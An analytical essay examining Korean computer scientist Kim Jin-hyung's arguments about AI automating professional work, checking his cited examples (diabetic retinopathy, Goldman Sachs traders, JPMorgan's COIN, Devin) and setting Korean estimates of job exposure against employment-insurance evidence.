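# Kim Jin-hyung on AI, jobs and the future of work in Korea

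## Who Kim Jin-hyung is and how jobs became part of Korea's AI debate

Kim Jin-hyung (김진형, born 1949) is a Korean computer scientist who has worked on software and artificial intelligence since the 1970s. Kim taught for almost three decades at KAIST, a science and technology university in Daejeon, and was the first director of the Software Policy and Research Institute (SPRi), a Korean public policy institute. In talks, interviews and a popular book, Kim has argued that AI automates decisions as well as manual work, that this exposes professional jobs to automation, and that Korea has to change how it educates and retrains people.

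Korea is an unusual place to make that argument. Much of the public first encountered AI during one week in March 2016, when a computer program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. The country also expects its working-age population to fall very steeply, so people may see a machine that can do a person's job as either a threat or a relief.

### From software to software policy

The outline of Kim's career comes mostly from a short biography on a slide in Kim's talk *AGI시대의 도래, 대학교육의 역할을 다시 묻는다* (Kim, 2026). In the talk, Kim asked what universities are for once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The biography had been pasted into a chatbot to test whether it could then write an acrostic on Kim's name.

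By that account, Kim started in 1973 as a software developer at KIST, a government research institute. Kim then earned a doctorate at UCLA under Judea Pearl, whose work on Bayesian networks gave computers a way to reason from uncertain evidence. After doing AI research at Hughes in the United States, Kim ran an AI laboratory at KAIST from 1985 to 2014 and trained about 100 master's and doctoral graduates. Kim worked on Bayesian networks, neural networks and pattern recognition, and helped steer early Korean AI research towards processing Korean script and language. Kim also directed the Center for AI Research, which KAIST hosted from 1990 to 2002.

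Kim, then president of Incheon JEI University, explained the move into policy in an SPRi interview, *새로운 패러다임의 변화에 선제적으로 대응하길*. Kim had urged students to found software companies, then watched some of them leave the industry in despair. Customers copied their programs illegally. Government buyers took the source code and the right to resell it, and often refused to let developers work remotely. Kim concluded that software policy needed a research institute to support it and persuaded the government to set up SPRi. Officials disliked creating new institutes, so SPRi began as an annex to an existing agency, which Kim still regrets.

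Kim became director of SPRi around 2013 or 2014 and left sometime between July 2016 and April 2019. Kim says SPRi was founded when the government was merging science and information technology into one ministry, which happened in 2013, and the KAIST post ended in 2014. Kim signed a column as SPRi's director in July 2016, but by April 2019 was a former director and head of the AI Research Institute (AIRI). In October 2019 Kim was a professor at Chung-Ang University. The JEI interview is undated, but Kim cites 2022 rankings in it, so the presidency covers that year or a time soon after.

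Jobs hardly figure in this story. Kim is proudest of two things from the SPRi years: the slogan of a "software-centric society" and a programme to teach basic computing to university students of every subject. The slogan became policy, and *Humans and Machines in the Evolution of AI in Korea* (Zhang, 2016) lists it among the government aims behind new research funding for AI. Kim had campaigned for software for about twenty years before the public began to worry about AI, so part of his remedy is older than his argument about employment. The argument may still be right, but it's worth checking that the remedy follows from it.

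### AI as the automation of decisions

Kim (2019) wrote on a slide in *인공지능 시대에 대응하는 소프트웨어정책연구소의 역할* that the essence of AI is the automation of decision-making by algorithm. In the diagram beside this definition, an algorithm (a sequence of instructions) takes data from sensors or other inputs and produces an action. People can write the algorithm by hand, or a machine can learn it from data. Kim adds programs that try something and correct themselves, and algorithms that produce other algorithms.

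Kim explained the two main routes in more detail in an October 2019 keynote, which appears in SPRi's *AI가 주도하는 미래 한국* (2019). The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s stored human knowledge as "if this condition, then this action" rules. The program chained these rules together to reach a conclusion and could show how it got there. A neural network starts without such rules. Training adjusts all its numerical weights until each input yields the output the trainers want.

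Go is a good illustration because players only ever decide where to put the next stone. According to Kim's slides, programmers had been coding search procedures for the game since the 1950s, and most of their programs played at about the level of a strong amateur. AlphaGo, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, combined search with learning from 160,000 recorded human games, then learned by playing against copies of itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It began with random moves and overtook AlphaGo in four days.

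This makes it possible to automate office work as well. A machine that replaces manual labour needs a repetitive physical task, whereas software that replaces a person's judgement needs the information that person used and some way to tell good answers from bad ones. In the card fraud example from Kim's column in SPRi's *Monthly Software Oriented Society* (2016), the inputs are the place, the goods and the customer's usual spending, and the possible outputs are to allow the payment, ask for more information or refuse it. The method is the same whether the person who used to make the decision was a clerk or a specialist with ten years of training.

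The definition is so wide that a payroll program would arguably qualify. Kim more or less accepts this, since the April 2019 slides describe software as coded experience and knowledge, which people call AI once it performs as well as a human. Kim's argument about AI and jobs is therefore largely an argument about software and jobs. The definition also doesn't determine how many jobs will be lost. Most jobs combine many decisions with conversation, errands and legal responsibility, and a company can automate several of the decisions and still need the person. Researchers use the word "exposure" for the degree to which AI could do the tasks of an occupation, which is not the same as the number of jobs lost.

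By March 2026 Kim had added that AI can present options but cannot decide, and that human beings have to decide and take responsibility. This seems to conflict with his 2019 wording. There are other ways to describe the tension, but I think the two statements are compatible if "decision" meant an output in 2019, such as "this payment looks fraudulent", which software can produce, and by 2026 meant a commitment that somebody has to answer for.

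*Correction to the paragraph above: the garbled sentence beginning "I think" should read "The two statements are compatible if 'decision' changes its meaning between them."*

### AlphaGo and the worry about jobs

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 and won four of the five games, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. Computers had beaten people at chess long before, but Go was different because it has so many possible moves, and World Economic Forum (2016) noted that players believed the game relied on intuition. Many professionals describe their own skill the same way. Kim later made the connection for medicine, writing in the 2026 slides that an experienced doctor's intuition is really pattern recognition.

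Korea was also behind in AI at the time of the match. The Korea Times' *Korea faces long road in AI drive* (2016) reported that AI had received only 3 percent of the roughly 600 billion won invested in software over five years. Korean AI technology scored 75 points on an official index for 2014, compared with 100 for the United States and 89.3 for Japan.

Kim took the AlphaGo shock as good news. In the July 2016 column, Kim complained that twenty years of calls for a stronger software industry had gone unanswered, but now every television discussion and newspaper column opened with AlphaGo. Kim wished that the people talking about AlphaGo would notice that it was software. In an October 2019 slide title, Kim called the AlphaGo affair "paradoxical luck" for Korea. Korea JoongAng Daily's editorial *The AlphaGo shock* expressed a similar view, with the hope that the defeat would turn the country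 away from its reliance on hardware. But Kim recalled in the JEI interview that several state research institutes began to compete for control of AI policy after the match, and that SPRi's standing suffered badly.

The worry about jobs, at least among specialists, predated Lee Sedol's match against AlphaGo. Two months before it, Lee (2016), in *SW중심사회에서의 미래 일자리 연구*, estimated for SPRi how many Korean jobs computers might take over. The match gave the subject a much larger audience. In June 2016 SPRi's *Monthly Software Oriented Society* (2016) carried a column on young people's jobs and education in the age of AI. Hyung-Gu Lynn, a Korea scholar at the University of British Columbia, included the replacement of labour by robots among the worrying trends that the match brought to mind. Four years later the reporter Seungjin Lee, in *Do Not Fear the AI Era*, still opened an article on work with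 AI's superiority at Go and many people's fear of having no place in the workforce.

These are impressions from commentators and journalists, and they can't show how many Koreans were afraid or how much of the fear came from Go. Kim's July 2016 column does not mention job losses. It is a cheerful description of useful systems, from cameras that read number plates in car parks to machines that sort letters into the order of the postman's route. The April 2019 slides are darker in tone and include a timeline that starts with hunters and finishes with "the end of labour".

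### A country running short of workers

*AIと韓国労働市場の変化* (Bang, 2026), a Korea Labor Institute presentation, begins with an OECD projection of how working-age populations will change between 2023 and 2060. Korea's projected fall is the steepest, ahead of Lithuania's and Poland's and well ahead of Japan's. Bang concludes that if AI replaces labour in a country whose workforce is shrinking this much, the effect is by no means bad. Bang also thinks Korea has to adopt AI to stay competitive because its economy depends so heavily on foreign trade.

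That is a serious objection to any simple story of mass unemployment, but it applies to the economy as a whole. A shortage of workers in 2045 does little to help an accountant who loses a job in 2027. On skills, Bang makes the related point that a country can have large-scale unemployment in declining industries and a chronic shortage of experts in new ones, because people cannot easily move between them.

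Kim's 2019 slides also treat ageing as a market and as a burden on the individual. In the October keynote, Kim suggests that the city of Gwangju build a business on AI services for elderly people with dementia. In the April talk, Kim writes that if working life demands entirely different abilities every ten years, someone who lives to 100 would have to change five or six times, and asks whether that is possible.

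### Slides, interviews and a column

Most of what Kim has put forward about jobs survives as terse slides. The October 2019 keynote had about 40 slides for a 40-minute slot, so Kim must have given much of the reasoning aloud. Without the speech, the phrase "useless class ??" on an April 2019 slide could be a prediction, a provocation or a topic for discussion.

Many of the boldest lines are quotations from other people. Both 2019 decks have a slide on diagnosing diabetic eye disease with the claim that algorithms could replace 80 percent of doctors. The claim is in quotation marks, with no speaker named. Kim's choice to show it is some evidence of sympathy, but weak grounds for attributing the figure to Kim. Its appearance in both decks adds no support, since Kim reused whole slides from one talk to the next.

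The 2026 deck needs even more care, because some of its material came through chatbots. Kim credits Google's Gemini on a slide about hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact) and how often they occur, and a conversation with the search chatbot Perplexity on a slide about data centres. The same deck reproduces a hallucination about Kim, a May 2023 answer from Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, falsely stating that Kim had died the previous December.

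Kim's July 2016 column and his JEI interview are better evidence of his views than his slides. Kim signed the column, which first ran in *Digital Times* as the fourth in a series on AlphaGo. In the interview, he says that AI destroys existing jobs very quickly but also creates many new ones, which appear only if people acquire the abilities they need. Where a slide is ambiguous, the interview is the best guide to what he meant.

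In an October 2019 talk, Kim dismissed AGI as a remote product of the imagination. The title of the March 2026 talk announces its arrival. Forecasts about work from the two talks therefore rest on quite different ideas of what the technology can do.

Kim Jin-hyung is easily confused with others who share the surname. Kim Kyung-jin wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Reshaping of Society* (2026), an online book whose first chapter is about the reorganisation of work. Kim Jung-ho, an electrical engineer, and Kim Dae-sik, a brain scientist, are also KAIST professors. So is Kim Yeoung-hwan, who told the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* that press coverage around AlphaGo had left a gap between the real technology and the reports.

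## How Kim says AI takes over work, and which occupations are exposed

Kim's argument about jobs, pieced together from many slides, begins with the claim that an expert's judgement is partly pattern recognition, so a system that learns from enough examples can copy it. Once somebody has paid to train the system, each further use costs almost nothing. Employers then need fewer people to do the task and more people who can check the system's work and direct it.

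*The Labor Market Even AI Doesn't Know* (Jo, 2026) describes the view that AI will replace a large share of white-collar work as already widely accepted in Korea. The steps leading to that conclusion have received less attention, and the last one is the weakest.

### From a task to a job

The step about cost comes from Kim's March 2026 slides, where Kim compares AI to electricity, which flows to anyone who wants it. Kim writes that training a model and building the servers are expensive, but that after that, handling more work adds no cost.

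"No additional cost" is too strong, because electricity and computing bills rise with use, but the sum can be very small compared with a salary. An excerpt from Kim's popular book *AI 최강의 수업* (November 2020), on the bookseller Librairie Coréenne's page *AI's Strongest Class*, describes Amelia, a "digital human" that does call-centre and accounting work around the clock for $1,800 a month.

Kim's comparison leaves out the cost of checking AI's work. If a model reviews a contract in ten seconds and a lawyer needs an hour to check the review, the lawyer's time accounts for most of the price. Kim insists elsewhere in the same talk that people must verify what AI produces, so by his own account a usable result isn't free.

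Whether automating a task reduces jobs also depends on demand. Suppose a law firm reviews 1,000 contracts a year at 30 hours each, and software cuts the human part to 3 hours. The firm needs a tenth of the hours if the number of contracts stays the same, but just as many as before if lower prices attract ten times as many contracts. For jobs to survive, demand has to grow as fast as productivity, and the extra work still has to require a person. Kim doesn't address either condition in his slides, and his cases differ a lot on both.

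AI can also change a worker's value without changing the number of workers. A column from UNIST, a science and technology university in Ulsan, describes an experiment by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's team with 5,172 customer support agents at a large American company. An AI assistant raised their productivity by 14 percent on average. The weakest fifth improved by 34 percent, while the strongest fifth hardly improved at all. The columnist worries that if ordinary workers can perform like experts, expertise will become less scarce. This fits the first half of Kim's argument well, since the tool seems to pass on skill that used to take years to acquire. But the experts would lose pay, and perhaps not jobs.

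### Doctors

Kim's main medical example is diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people who have had diabetes for a long time. In the April 2019 slides, Kim wrote that Google's automatic system had a precision of 90 percent, compared with 83 percent for specialists, and cut the time for a result from two hours to a few seconds. He cited no study for these figures. He also wrote that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the system in April 2018, but he appears to have confused it with IDx-DR, another company's retinopathy device, which the agency cleared that month.

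The system only judges from a picture of the eye whether the disease is present. According to the excerpt on Librairie Coréenne's page, more than 400 million people are at risk, and many in developing countries miss timely treatment because there are too few ophthalmologists. Where nobody was examining these patients before, the software takes no one's job, and each patient it flags still needs a doctor. The system is therefore a good example of AI copying expert judgement, but it doesn't show AI removing experts. Kim himself celebrates this use of AI in 2026 as the "democratisation of medicine", with smartphones bringing top-level diagnosis to remote places.

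The unattributed line in Kim's 2019 slides about replacing 80 percent of doctors almost certainly goes back to the Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla. In *Do we Need Doctors or Algorithms?*, Khosla argued that a computer could handle most routine diagnoses at least as well as the median doctor. The closest the essay comes to a basis for the number is his remark that 80 percent of doctors are below the top 20 percent, which is true by definition. Khosla thought patients would eventually not need the average doctor, but would need the best 10 or 20 percent for at least two more decades. He still saw a role for the others in bedside manner, advice and care.

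Khosla's claim changed as others reported it. Liu (2012), a primary care doctor who heard Khosla speak in San Francisco, reported, as Kim does, that machines would replace 80 percent of doctors. According to Citeline's *Machines Can Replace 80% Of What Doctors Do*, Khosla said at another conference that machines could replace 80 percent of what a typical doctor does. These forecasts are very different, because a doctor who hands over 80 percent of the work might see five times as many patients rather than be replaced.

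In another version, in Kim's book, AI researchers predict that 80 percent of doctors' work will be automated within ten years. Unless Kim had a separate source, he 	attributed an investor's provocative claim to AI researchers as a group and gave it a deadline of 2030. The year before, Kim had shown a survey in which AI researchers expected surgery to be automated in the 2050s.

Khosla's forecast about diagnosis has held up much better than the one about doctors. He expected that within 10 to 15 years a phone would give people a more accurate opinion than the average physician. In 2026 Kim showed a chart under the heading that OpenAI's GPT-5 surpasses human experts in medical practice. The chart supports a narrower claim, because the test consists of exam questions with images and patient records, and the human group is labeled "pre-licensed". It is still strong evidence that AI can reason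 well about a case that somebody has already written up.

No country has replaced most of its doctors in the meantime. Burleigh (2025) reported in *The 'Godfather of AI' says this sector will be safe* that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who expects AI to replace most workers, thinks health care will hold up better than other sectors. Even in health care, Hinton sees jobs only for the very skilled.

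### Share traders and lawyers

In both of his 2019 talks, Kim said the investment bank Goldman Sachs had cut its share traders from 600 to 2. He took the figure from a Korean magazine, which had taken it from MIT Technology Review (2017). The original figure covers only the US cash equities desk at the bank's New York headquarters, which had 600 traders at its height in 2000 and two in early 2017.

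The fall took about 17 years, and much of the software was ordinary automated trading, with only some of it using machine learning. The programs also needed 200 computer engineers to support them. Counting those engineers, the desk went from 600 people to 202, still a fall of two-thirds. For currency trading, the Goldman executive Marty Chavez gave a ratio of four traders to one engineer.

Kim's slide goes further than its source in two places. Its title asks whether AI will become the "hand of God" in stock investment, but these traders carried out clients' orders rather than choosing investments. Kim also wrote that Goldman planned to automate most of the 146 steps in a public share offering, whereas Chavez had said "many".

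More demand for trading could not have saved these traders' jobs, because a program can execute the additional trades too. Goldman employed about 9,000 computer engineers by then, roughly a third of its staff, so Kim is right that some work moved to the people who build and direct the systems. The bank's chief information officer, Elisha Wiesel, spoke of people who had been able to adapt and change the nature of their jobs (Goldman Sachs, 2017), which describes those who stayed.

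Kim's example from law is COIN, short for Contract Intelligence, a program at the bank JPMorgan Chase. In SPRi's October 2019 conference book, Kim described it as doing 360,000 hours of lawyers' work instantly. According to the 2026 slides, COIN handles paperwork that used to take a week, at a rate of 12,000 items per second.

Kim's speed for COIN, 12,000 agreements a second, is wrong. The figures come from JPMorgan Chase's *Redefining the Financial Services Industry*, a letter by the bank's chief operating officer, which says COIN could extract 150 attributes from 12,000 annual credit agreements "in seconds", compared with as many as 360,000 hours a year by hand. The 12,000 is the number of agreements in a year, and someone along the way turned it into a number per second. Kim credits a post on the blogging site Medium, so the error may not have started with him.

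The 360,000 hours are an upper figure, and ThinkAdvisor (2017) reported that they belonged to both lawyers and loan officers. They come to 30 hours for each of the 12,000 agreements. At 2,000 working hours a year, they equal about 180 full-time jobs, though the letter gives no number of jobs lost. COIN took over finding and recording terms in loan agreements, which is different work from negotiating them or advising a client whether to sign. Growth in demand for loans probably won't replace much of the lost work, since a bank is unlikely to make many more loans just because reading the paperwork has become cheaper.

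Kim points out that COIN was a special-purpose system, whereas anyone can now ask a language model to find the harmful clauses in a contract, with no programming. This matters more for jobs than the speed does, because a general model makes it worthwhile to automate a task that comes up twice a year, while a bank will build a dedicated program only for a task it repeats thousands of times.

### Programmers

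Kim did not list programmers among the threatened professions in 2019. In the April talk, Kim treated a shortage of software engineers as a bottleneck for AI. In 2026 Kim writes that AI has already automated repetitive development work and implements program logic dozens of times faster than people. Kim's example is Devin, a system introduced as an "AI software engineer". It works out what a program has to do, writes the code, tests it, and revises it based on the results.

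Kim gives no source for the speed, and writing code is only part of making software. Someone still has to find out what the customer wants, and writing code faster doesn't ensure that the software meets that need. But Kim's account of how the job changes has held up. He says companies now look for designers who can verify AI's code and connect it to business value. By late 2026 AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies, and engineers increasingly directed the AI and reviewed its work.

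This is the fourth step of the argument in practice, and it doesn't determine how many programmers a company will want. Cheaper software could lead to much more software, since many small businesses have never been able to afford their own. Whether that extra work needs programmers depends on how much of the directing and reviewing will also be done by AI.

### What AI researchers expected in 2016

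Kim's April 2019 talk also included a table of dates by which AI would do various jobs better than people. The dates come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which surveyed researchers with papers at two leading machine learning conferences. The 352 respondents, about a fifth of those invited, answered in May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

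Kim's table gives the years when AI becomes able to do certain tasks, with 2024 for translation, 2026 for writing a high-school essay, 2027 for driving a truck, 2053 for surgery and 2103 for AI research. It omits that each date marks a 50 percent chance. As Kim's heading makes clear, the dates are for when such AI becomes possible, and a hospital may take a long time to buy a surgical machine after one can be built.

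Above the table, Kim wrote that all human jobs would be automated in 120 years. That forecast depends heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked most respondents when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave an even chance within 45 years. When they asked another group about every *occupation* instead, the figure was 122 years. The two questions are logically very similar. Apparently even specialists find it much easier to imagine AI doing all the tasks than all the jobs, and Kim's argument contains the same gap between tasks and jobs.

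A decade later, the early predicted dates look about right or slightly late. Translation only had to match a fluent amateur, and language models can now do that. The essay had to earn high marks in a school history class and get past plagiarism detectors. In his 2026 slides, Kim describes students pasting in AI-written essays as a threat to the university itself. The dates for truck driving and surgery have not arrived yet, and both require a machine that can act safely in the physical world.

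The forecast for AI research looks far too late. Respondents' median estimates ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied, and Kim's date of 2103 falls within that range. But Kim now describes AI "co-scientists" that search the literature, form hypotheses and write papers, and by late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of research at the leading laboratories, under human supervision. AI advanced just as fast in mathematics. The respondents expected it to match the best students in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, around 2050. Kim reports in his slides that Google and OpenAI systems performed at gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a different but also very hard contest.

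These wrong forecasts support Kim, who was worried about intellectual work when the specialists he cited thought much of it was safe for decades. They do not show that the same specialists were too cautious about truck driving or surgery.

### From a remote fantasy to the "AGI era"

In October 2019, Kim was more cautious than the survey's respondents. He dismissed AGI as remote and wrote that only narrow AI existed, meaning systems that each do one kind of task. By March 2026, he was announcing the AGI era.

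Both talks use the example of a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, written by OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. In 2019 Kim showed it on a slide about fabricating stories. In 2026 he used it to illustrate GPT-2's storytelling on a slide about the move to GPT-3.5, which could also hold a technical conversation. In later slides, Kim argues that as models grew, they began to do things nobody had programmed them to do, including solving mathematical problems, translating, writing code and reasoning in steps. He tests this with small puzzles, such as giving a chatbot a few examples of an invented function that adds up a number's digits and asking it to continue.

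Kim had a reason to change his mind, because a single model that can do many kinds of work is hard to call narrow. Such a model also strengthens the argument about jobs more than any of the individual cases does, because an employer no longer has to pay for a new system for each task.

Kim divides the future into three stages. In the first, AI is a tool that carries out particular tasks on command, and people compete to use it best. In the second, it is an agent that receives a goal, then plans and carries out the steps. Kim describes the human as the manager and AI as the executor, and says the difficult question is how much authority to hand over. In the third, which comes with AGI and superintelligence, AI is a companion, and Kim says this stage brings "the end of labour" and the start of a new civilisation.

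Kim calls this a scenario and gives no dates. The talk's title is premature by the scenario's own terms, since AGI belongs to the third stage and most of the working systems on the slides are tools or agents. Kim also doesn't explain in the slides how the second stage leads to the third. A society could have very capable agents for a long time and still have plenty of paid work, if people want more of what the agents make possible or prefer a human for some jobs.

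### What Kim leaves to people

Kim says three tasks remain for humans even in the AGI era: defining the problem, verifying the answer and taking responsibility for the result. Answers need verification because language models produce likely sentences and have no built-in way to check facts, so Kim considers it impossible to eliminate hallucinations. He thinks defining the problem and taking responsibility depend on context and values that a person has to supply.

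The same slides contain good evidence against the claim about verification. Devin tests and corrects its own code. Kim describes reasoning models that form a hypothesis, check it and go back when it fails, and one of his remedies for hallucination is to have several models check one another's answers. None of this guarantees a correct answer, but human checkers make mistakes too. An employer will want to know whether the AI's remaining errors are rarer or cost less than those a person would catch.

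That will vary by occupation. An agent can do much of a programmer's routine checking because a program either passes a test or fails it. No comparable test shows whether a contract clause is harmful, because that depends on what the client is trying to achieve. Models can also make the same mistake, particularly if they learned from similar data, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

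Problem definition is also less safe from AI than Kim suggests. His slides list "restructuring the problem definition" among the functions of Deep Research, a type of AI agent that gathers sources and writes reports. Agents can already turn a vague request into a precise question. A person still has to decide what they want, but a company needs few people to do that.

Responsibility is the most durable of the three, because it doesn't depend on what AI can do. A harmed patient needs somebody to hold to account, and a court cannot usefully punish a program. Lawmakers could still change who is liable. But the role Kim is defending may not employ many people, since one doctor could sign for a system that reads an entire city's scans.

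## What Korean evidence says about jobs at risk

Kim's cases come mostly from American companies, and none includes a figure for Korean jobs. In January 2016, SPRi published an estimate by its researcher Lee Dong-hyun that 63 percent of Korean workers were in occupations at high risk of computerisation, compared with 47 percent of American workers.

Kim was almost certainly still SPRi's director when the study came out, and Lee took a diagram of the path to a "software-centric society" from a 2015 work by Kim. But the analysis is Lee's, and it is unclear whether Kim ever relied on the 63 percent figure.

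### How SPRi arrived at 63 percent

The risk scores come from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who published them in 2013 for 702 American occupations. Machine learning specialists picked 70 occupations they could judge with confidence and decided whether computers could take over each one in the near future. Frey and Osborne combined these judgements with US government data on how much each occupation requires nine things they considered hard to automate: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped or awkward positions, originality, fine arts, social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others. From this they estimated the probability that computers could take over each of the 702 occupations. A score of 0.7 or more counts as high risk.

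Lee applied the American scores to Korean occupations. Both countries publish tables linking their occupations to an international list, so Lee used that list to match Korean occupations with American ones. When a Korean occupation matched several American ones, Lee removed the matches that looked wrong and took a simple average of the rest. Korean "singers", for example, matched both "musicians and singers" (0.074) and "music directors and composers" (0.015). Lee dropped the second because it is a different job, which left singers with a score of 0.074.

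Finally, Lee counted the workers using 2013 data. Statistics Korea gave headcounts only for broader groups of occupations, so Lee averaged the scores within each group. Averaging can change the count a lot when a group's score is near the cut-off. If a group contains one occupation at 0.95 and another at 0.50, the average is 0.725, and everybody in the group counts as high risk, including workers in the occupation at 0.50.

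Lee gives examples of high-risk and low-risk jobs but doesn't rank them. Accountants, tax accountants and customs brokers, all coveted jobs in Korea, are at high risk. Software developers, doctors, primary school teachers, lawyers and clergy are at low risk. The low-risk examples are a problem for Kim's argument, because his main cases include doctors, lawyers and programmers. SPRi wasn't consistent about these jobs. In June 2016, slides by Lee and a colleague, Cho Won-young, listed medicine and law among the services that intelligent software replaces.

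The method gives a Korean accountant the same score as an American one, so Korea's figure is higher only because a larger share of Korean workers are in high-scoring occupations. The size of the gap is uncertain. Kim Se-um of the Korea Labor Institute, a government-funded research body, put the Korean high-risk share at 55 to 57 percent in 2015, which would shrink the gap by between a third and a half.

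Lee warns that Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs would actually disappear, and that the other 53 percent of American workers aren't necessarily safe. By the end of the study, however, Lee drops this caution and describes the 63 percent as people whose jobs are likely to disappear within 10 to 20 years.

### The jobs that software creates

In *미래 일자리의 금맥, 소프트웨어*, published by SPRi in August 2016, Cho Won-young and Lee Dong-hyun (2016) pointed out that people have worried for 200 years about machines taking jobs, while new technology has kept creating occupations. By their count, information technology accounted for about 3.32 million Korean jobs, or 13 percent of the total. About 950,000 of these were in the technology industries themselves, and the rest were office jobs that depend on computers. The 3.32 million figure is a high estimate of software's effect, because Lee and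 Cho's June slides show that it includes almost 210,000 people who assemble electrical and electronic parts.

To forecast new jobs, Cho and Lee looked at five fields: smart cars, virtual reality, 3D printing, connected devices and cloud computing. They identified 76 new groups of occupations, from developers of self-driving algorithms to doctors who treat patients in virtual reality. To estimate the number of jobs, they projected the size of each market in 2025 and multiplied it by the number of workers per billion won of sales. In virtual reality, they expected a software market of 4.6 trillion won to support about 56,000 jobs, or 12 per billion won. The hardware market would be almost twice as large but support only 26,000 jobs. Across all five fields, they forecast about 261,000 jobs in 2025, 54 percent of them in software.

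The forecast of 261,000 jobs is a weaker reply to the 63 percent figure than it looks. By the same calculation, about 60,000 of those jobs already existed in 2016, so the increase is closer to 200,000. Cho and Lee also didn't account for people moving in from other industries, and a programmer who leaves a bank to work on smart cars isn't an extra job for the country. Even the full 261,000 is about 1 percent of Korean employment, while 63 percent is roughly 16 million people. Subtracting one number from the other would be a mistake, though, because the 16 million are exposed workers, not lost jobs.

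Later data partly supports Cho and Lee. Bang, the Korea Labor Institute researcher who links AI to Korea's shrinking workforce, found that IT system and web specialists grew from 1.3 percent of insured employment in 2018 to 2.1 percent in 2023, while accounting and finance clerks fell from 2.9 to 2.5 percent. The share of legal professionals almost tripled, to 0.3 percent, and the share of legal clerks fell by two-thirds. The official occupation codes changed during these years, so some of these shifts may only reflect jobs being reclassified.

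### One occupation, 100 different jobs

The main objection to the 63 percent figure is that it gives everyone in an occupation the same risk, although their tasks may be very different. A junior researcher may collect material while a senior one manages projects and decides what to study, so a program that collects material well threatens the junior researcher's job much more.

The invented example below shows how much this can change a count. It assumes an occupation of 100 accountants and calls a worker "high risk" if software could do at least 70 percent of that person's hours. (Frey and Osborne's 0.7 is a probability and not a share of hours, but it hides differences between workers in the same way.)

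| Invented group | Workers | Hours software could do | High risk by own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly bookkeeping | 40 | 95% | 40 |
| Bookkeeping and client work | 40 | 65% | 0 |
| Mostly advising clients | 20 | 40% | 0 |
| Whole occupation | 100 | 72% on average | 40 |

All 100 accountants are high risk when counted by occupation, because software could do more than 70 percent of their hours on average, but only 40 are high risk when counted by their own tasks. Counting by occupation can also understate the risk. If software could do only 25 percent of the advisers' hours, the average would fall below 70 percent and none of the accountants would count as high risk, though the 40 bookkeepers would be as exposed as before.

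Neither count predicts how many accountants will lose their jobs. Software could do as much work as 72 full-time accountants here, so an employer who could rearrange the remaining work perfectly would need 28 people. The employer might need more, because tasks don't divide so neatly and cheaper accounting could bring in more clients.

Chang's *The Lee Jae-myung Administration's Artificial Intelligence Promotion Policy* gives more recent figures for generative AI. It reports that 9.8 percent of employed Koreans have jobs with potential for automation, and another 15.9 percent have jobs that AI could augment by helping the worker. These figures are a much better starting point than the 63 percent for asking who might be replaced, though they don't correct it, since they concern a different technology and use a different definition.

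### Total employment has hardly moved

Noh, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in the Korea Labor Institute report *AI와 노동의 공존*, used Korea's employment insurance records from 2019 to 2024, which make it possible to look for actual job losses. The records covered about 18 million of the country's 20.8 million employees in 2023. They leave out day labourers, people who work under 60 hours a month and many contractors, so they would not show a translator's loss of freelance work.

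Noh and colleagues measured exposure to generative AI with an index by the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues, which links what language models do to the abilities each occupation needs. Telemarketers and university professors are among the most exposed 5 percent, as are lawyers and clergy, whom SPRi had considered safe in 2016. Concrete workers and fishers are near the bottom of the ranking. An older index by Michael Webb, which compares the text of AI patents with job descriptions, puts chemical engineers near the top and telemarketers and professors near the bottom. Whether "exposed" jobs are found to be growing or shrinking therefore depends heavily on the index used.

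Employment did not fall in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, and pay grew slightly faster in them. An occupation 10 percentiles higher on the exposure index had about 0.9 percentage points more wage growth. The pay result is fragile, because most of the differences in pay and employment were close to zero when Noh and colleagues grouped occupations into fifths or tenths.

Noh and colleagues also followed about 8.2 million people who had jobs in 2019. More exposed workers were no more likely to be out of work by 2024. Their annual pay was about 0.6 percent (some 175,000 won) lower than it would otherwise have been, and they worked about a tenth of a day less per month. Both effects are only weakly significant. The pay result also needs caution because the researchers had to estimate 2024 pay from earlier years, as confirmed figures weren't available yet.

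In a July 2026 workshop paper, Bang compared the two indices over an earlier period, 2018 to 2023, using 4,633 combinations of occupation and industry. With Webb's index, which represents older AI, employment growth was about 6 percent lower for every 10-percentile increase in exposure. This result is again only weakly significant, and it appears only after adjusting for other technologies such as robots. With Felten's index for generative AI, Bang found no significant effect on employment but somewhat higher pay.

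But Bang's own check casts doubt on the reassuring part of this. Bang ran the same analysis for 2015 to 2018, before generative AI could have affected employment. It should have found no difference between occupations, but those later exposed to generative AI were already growing faster than others. As Bang warns, an occupation can therefore lose jobs to AI and still appear unharmed, because AI has only slowed its growth. Another version of the main analysis adjusts for earlier employment trends and still finds no significant effect, which makes a large hidden loss less likely but doesn't rule out a modest one.

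The timing limits both studies too. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, so Bang's data includes about one year of widely available generative AI, and Noh and colleagues' data includes two. Workers also started using the tools much faster than companies reorganised around them, and the time workers save doesn't reduce the payroll until employers redesign their jobs. Chang cites a Bank of Korea survey from August 2025 in which 51.8 percent of Korean workers had used generative AI for work, typically for five to seven hours a week. In an official survey of larger firms, only 6 percent had adopted AI in 2023.

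### Hiring can fall first

A company can cut jobs without dismissing anyone. If 5 percent of its staff leave each year and it stops replacing them, its workforce shrinks by only 5 percent a year, but it has no openings for people looking for a first job. The job market for graduates can therefore be very bad even when total employment is stable.

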